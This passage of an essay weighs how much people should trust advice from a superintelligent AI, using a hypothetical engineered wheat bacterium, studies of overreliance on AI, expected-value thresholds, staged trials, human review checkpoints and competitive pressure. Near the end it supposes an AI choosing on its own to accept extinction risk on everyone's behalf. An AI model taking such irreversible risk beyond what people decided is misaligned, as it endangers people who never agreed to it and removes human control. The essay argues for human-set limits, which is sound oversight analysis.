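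Looking at how the system reached its answer might help. *Evaluating expertise*, a post on judging human experts, contrasts "black box" methods, which are based only on past accuracy, with "clear box" methods, which involve finding out what makes an expert accurate. Clear box methods give a better idea of how far someone's expertise extends. People who can't follow a superintelligence's forecast for the wheat bacterium might still be able to find out that it relied on laboratory data and almost no field data, which would be a good reason to lower *t*.

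### When people trust AI too much

Morris and colleagues expect users who see an AI perform outstandingly in some areas to overestimate its abilities in its weakest ones. Experiments suggest this danger is real. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, including Mollick, gave business problems to 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. The AI made the consultants faster and better at most of the work. But on one problem, which the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, consultants who used the AI were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those who worked without it. A short training session in using the AI did not prevent this.

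The same year, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
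| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but wrong suggestions still misled the best-qualified group more often than not. These people were working in their own profession on problems they could solve without help. Someone assessing a design beyond human understanding would have no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

Both experiments are from 2023, and current models make far fewer mistakes. However, the results are about human behaviour, which may not improve as models do. If an adviser is wrong once in a thousand times instead of once in five, people get little practice at noticing its errors and have more reason to stop looking for them.

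### How sure is sure enough?

How reliable advice must be depends on what people could gain or lose by following it. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is right, *B* the benefit if it is right and *L* the loss if it is wrong, both measured against not acting. On average, acting is better than not acting if

pB > (1 − p)L,

which is the same as

p > L/(L + B).

A separate rule, from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a rough idea of the track record this requires. If people start by treating every success rate as equally likely, then after *n* successes and no failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If the loss is *k* times the benefit, that chance exceeds the threshold after about *k* successes.

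| Loss if the advice is wrong | Required probability of being right | Comparable successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1B | 9% | 0 |
| B | 50% | 1 |
| 10B | 91% | 10 |
| 100B | 99% | 100 |
| 1,000B | 99.9% | 1,000 |

Christiano's accelerator might belong in the top row. If a bad design only wastes the construction budget, and a good one would be worth ten times that budget, physicists should build it even if they think it has only a one-in-five chance of working. They can make that decision without following the argument. They would need a much better reason to proceed if the machine could do serious harm outside the laboratory.

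The wheat bacterium might belong in the bottom row. People would then need about a thousand comparable releases without a failure, and before the first release they have none. The system might say it was 99.99 per cent sure, but it could be poorly calibrated for this design even if it is well calibrated overall. The chance that the system's safety argument is flawed also limits how confident people should be.

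People seldom know *L* precisely, and the worst possibilities can account for most of its expected value. If a failure has a 99 per cent chance of causing a loss of *B* and a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss of 10,000*B*, the expected loss is about 101*B*. The threshold for acting is then about 99 per cent, even though a failure would probably be minor.

Not acting can be dangerous too. If fertiliser ran short and a famine began, the bacterium might save a hundred times as many people as in an ordinary year. The same possible harm would then be 10*B* instead of 1,000*B*, and the threshold would fall from 99.9 to 91 per cent. A rule against ever using anything people can't check would ignore this difference.

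### What precautions can achieve

Precautions can help by reducing the loss or by giving people better grounds for confidence. Monitoring and reversibility reduce the loss, but only in combination. If people notice a flaw in time with probability *m*, and can then prevent a share *r* of the harm, the expected loss from a flawed design is

L(1 − mr).

If either *m* or *r* is zero, the other makes no difference. With both at 90 per cent, a loss of 1,000*B* becomes 190*B*, and the required probability falls from 99.9 to 99.5 per cent.

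Staged release works the same way. If farmers first sow the wheat on 1 per cent of their land and any harm stays there, stopping at that stage prevents 99 per cent of the loss. The trial's value then depends on how likely it is to reveal a flaw.

| Chance that the trial reveals a flaw | Expected loss from a flawed design | Required probability of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000B | 99.9% |
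| 50% | 505B | 99.8% |
| 90% | 109B | 99.1% |
| 99% | 20B | 95% |

A short trial can't reveal a harm that takes decades to appear, so the threshold for that kind of harm stays at 99.9 per cent. It also stays there if the bacterium spreads beyond the trial fields before anyone notices the problem, because stopping the release would then be too late to prevent the harm.

People could also prefer designs they understand. Suppose an opaque design has a 98 per cent chance of being right. A simpler one offers only 80 per cent of the benefit, but people can examine it well enough to be 99.95 per cent sure it is right. Either design would cause the same loss if it failed.

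| Loss from a failure | Average result of the opaque design | Average result of the simpler design |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.96B | 0.80B |
| 10B | 0.78B | 0.79B |
| 1,000B | −19B | 0.30B |

A design that people cannot check is better when little can go wrong, but a simpler one that they can follow is better when failure would be terrible. An aligned system could offer both and explain what people would give up by choosing the simpler one.

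Another precaution is to have the system state its limits. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model with a known weakness could decline a task and recommend a more suitable model, or do the task and attach a warning. They acknowledge that information about uneven abilities might confuse some users. Warnings help only to the extent that the AI is more likely to give them when it is wrong. If 98 per cent of its designs are sound, and it attaches warnings to 80 per cent of the flawed ones and none of the sound ones, a design without a warning has about a 99.6 per cent chance of being sound. If it also attached warnings to half of the sound designs, that chance would fall to about 99.2 per cent, and people would probably throw away many good inventions.

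That would be enough for a loss of 100*B* but not for one of 1,000*B*. The remaining 20 per cent of flaws would include the hidden gaps.

Some precautions don't depend on the system recognising its own weakness. Mo proposes lighter checks on AI agents in fields where people have tested them extensively, and heavier checks on new uses. Agents would pause for human review at set points, such as when they move from exploring ideas to testing a hypothesis, or after a certain number of experiments. Mo would also trigger a review when an agent's confidence falls, but this would miss mistakes the agent is confident about.

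### Delay and competition

The drawbacks of a precaution can outweigh its benefits. Mo acknowledges that keeping detailed records of AI research takes computing power, storage and researchers' time, and may threaten privacy. For physical technologies, delay is probably the greater drawback. Suppose the wheat would provide equal benefits each year for a century, and people are 99.5 per cent sure that its design is sound. A thirty-year trial on 1 per cent of the land has a 90 per cent chance of revealing any flaw. If the design is sound, waiting for the trial gives up about 30 per cent of the benefit.

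| Loss from a failure | Average result of releasing at once | Average result of a trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 10B | 0.95B | 0.69B |
| 1,000B | −4.0B | 0.15B |

Waiting is better only if the harm from a failure would exceed about 67*B*. Requiring a thirty-year trial for every invention would therefore also do harm.

Precautions also become harder to maintain when rivals skip them. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason AI was a problem, because nobody can go slowly while others go fast, but then guessed that about a third of the problem would remain without competition, since most people want nicer things next year. These comments were about AI development in general, but a country deciding whether to sow untested wheat would face similar pressure.

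Suppose 100 countries could each release the bacterium. Each would gain *B* from its own release if the design is sound. If the design is flawed, each release adds 10*B* of harm to every country, because the microbe spreads. All the countries are 95 per cent sure that it is sound. A country that considers only the effect of its own decision on itself expects to gain

0.95B − 0.05 × 10B = 0.45B,

so it releases the bacterium. If all of them reason this way, each expects to end up with

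0.95B − 0.05 × 1,000B = −49B.

Every country would have done better under an agreement to wait. They could check compliance by testing soil for the bacterium's DNA, which would be much easier than verifying that the bacterium is safe. But they would have to reach the agreement before the first release, and a country facing famine would have a strong reason to refuse.

A developer with a large lead could be careful on its own. Christiano thought such a lead unlikely, because he expected the first developers of very powerful AI to have competitors with systems almost as good. With competitors that close, developers could not be very selective about how they used their AI, and they might overrule an aligned system that advised them to wait.

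### How much risk should a system take on people's behalf?

Even a system that knew its own reliability perfectly would have to decide how much risk to accept. The LessWrong post that distinguishes intelligence from wisdom compares this to skiing, where people accept a higher chance of crashing into a tree for a good day out. An aligned superintelligence might similarly raise the probability of human extinction because it judged the benefits worth it. The author would probably endorse such a decision on reflection, but finds it strange that people could build an aligned system that wiped them out by accident.

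Skiers choose the risk for themselves, whereas a superintelligence might choose it for everyone, including people who would not benefit. The total risk could also be much larger. A day's skiing carries very roughly a one-in-a-million chance of death, so someone who skis ten days a year for fifty years has about a 0.05 per cent chance of dying that way. An invention with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cause about 8,000 deaths on average. If a superintelligence produced a thousand such inventions a year for a century, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one would cause extinction would be about 9.5 per cent.

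The decision rule becomes unreliable when the stakes are enormous. If the benefit were a million times the loss, the rule would recommend acting on advice that had only about a one-in-a-million chance of being right. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging", after a story in which a stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. Anyone who only multiplies probabilities by payoffs will hand it over, however implausible the promise. The LessWrong post warns that an AI that maximises expected value could make the same mistake. Extinction would also prevent every future benefit, so *L* could be as large as *B*, and small changes in these two very uncertain guesses would then reverse the recommendation.

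A system could avoid this by keeping the total risk of catastrophe below a fixed limit, however large the promised benefits. Inventions that made extinction less likely, such as a defence against pandemics, could leave room for some further risk within that limit. People would presumably want to set the limit themselves, although they would disagree about it. Farmers facing famine, for example, might accept risks that people with plenty of food would not.

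Such a limit would be very strict for individual inventions. If people accepted a one-in-ten-thousand risk of extinction over a century and expected 100,000 new technologies, each could carry a risk of only about one in a billion. No field trial could show that a risk was that low, and if a safety argument were flawed, the true risk could easily be much larger. The system would do better to make most of its inventions incapable of harming more than a small area, like the version of the wheat bacterium that dies without an added nutrient. People could then save their most demanding checks for the few inventions that need to spread.
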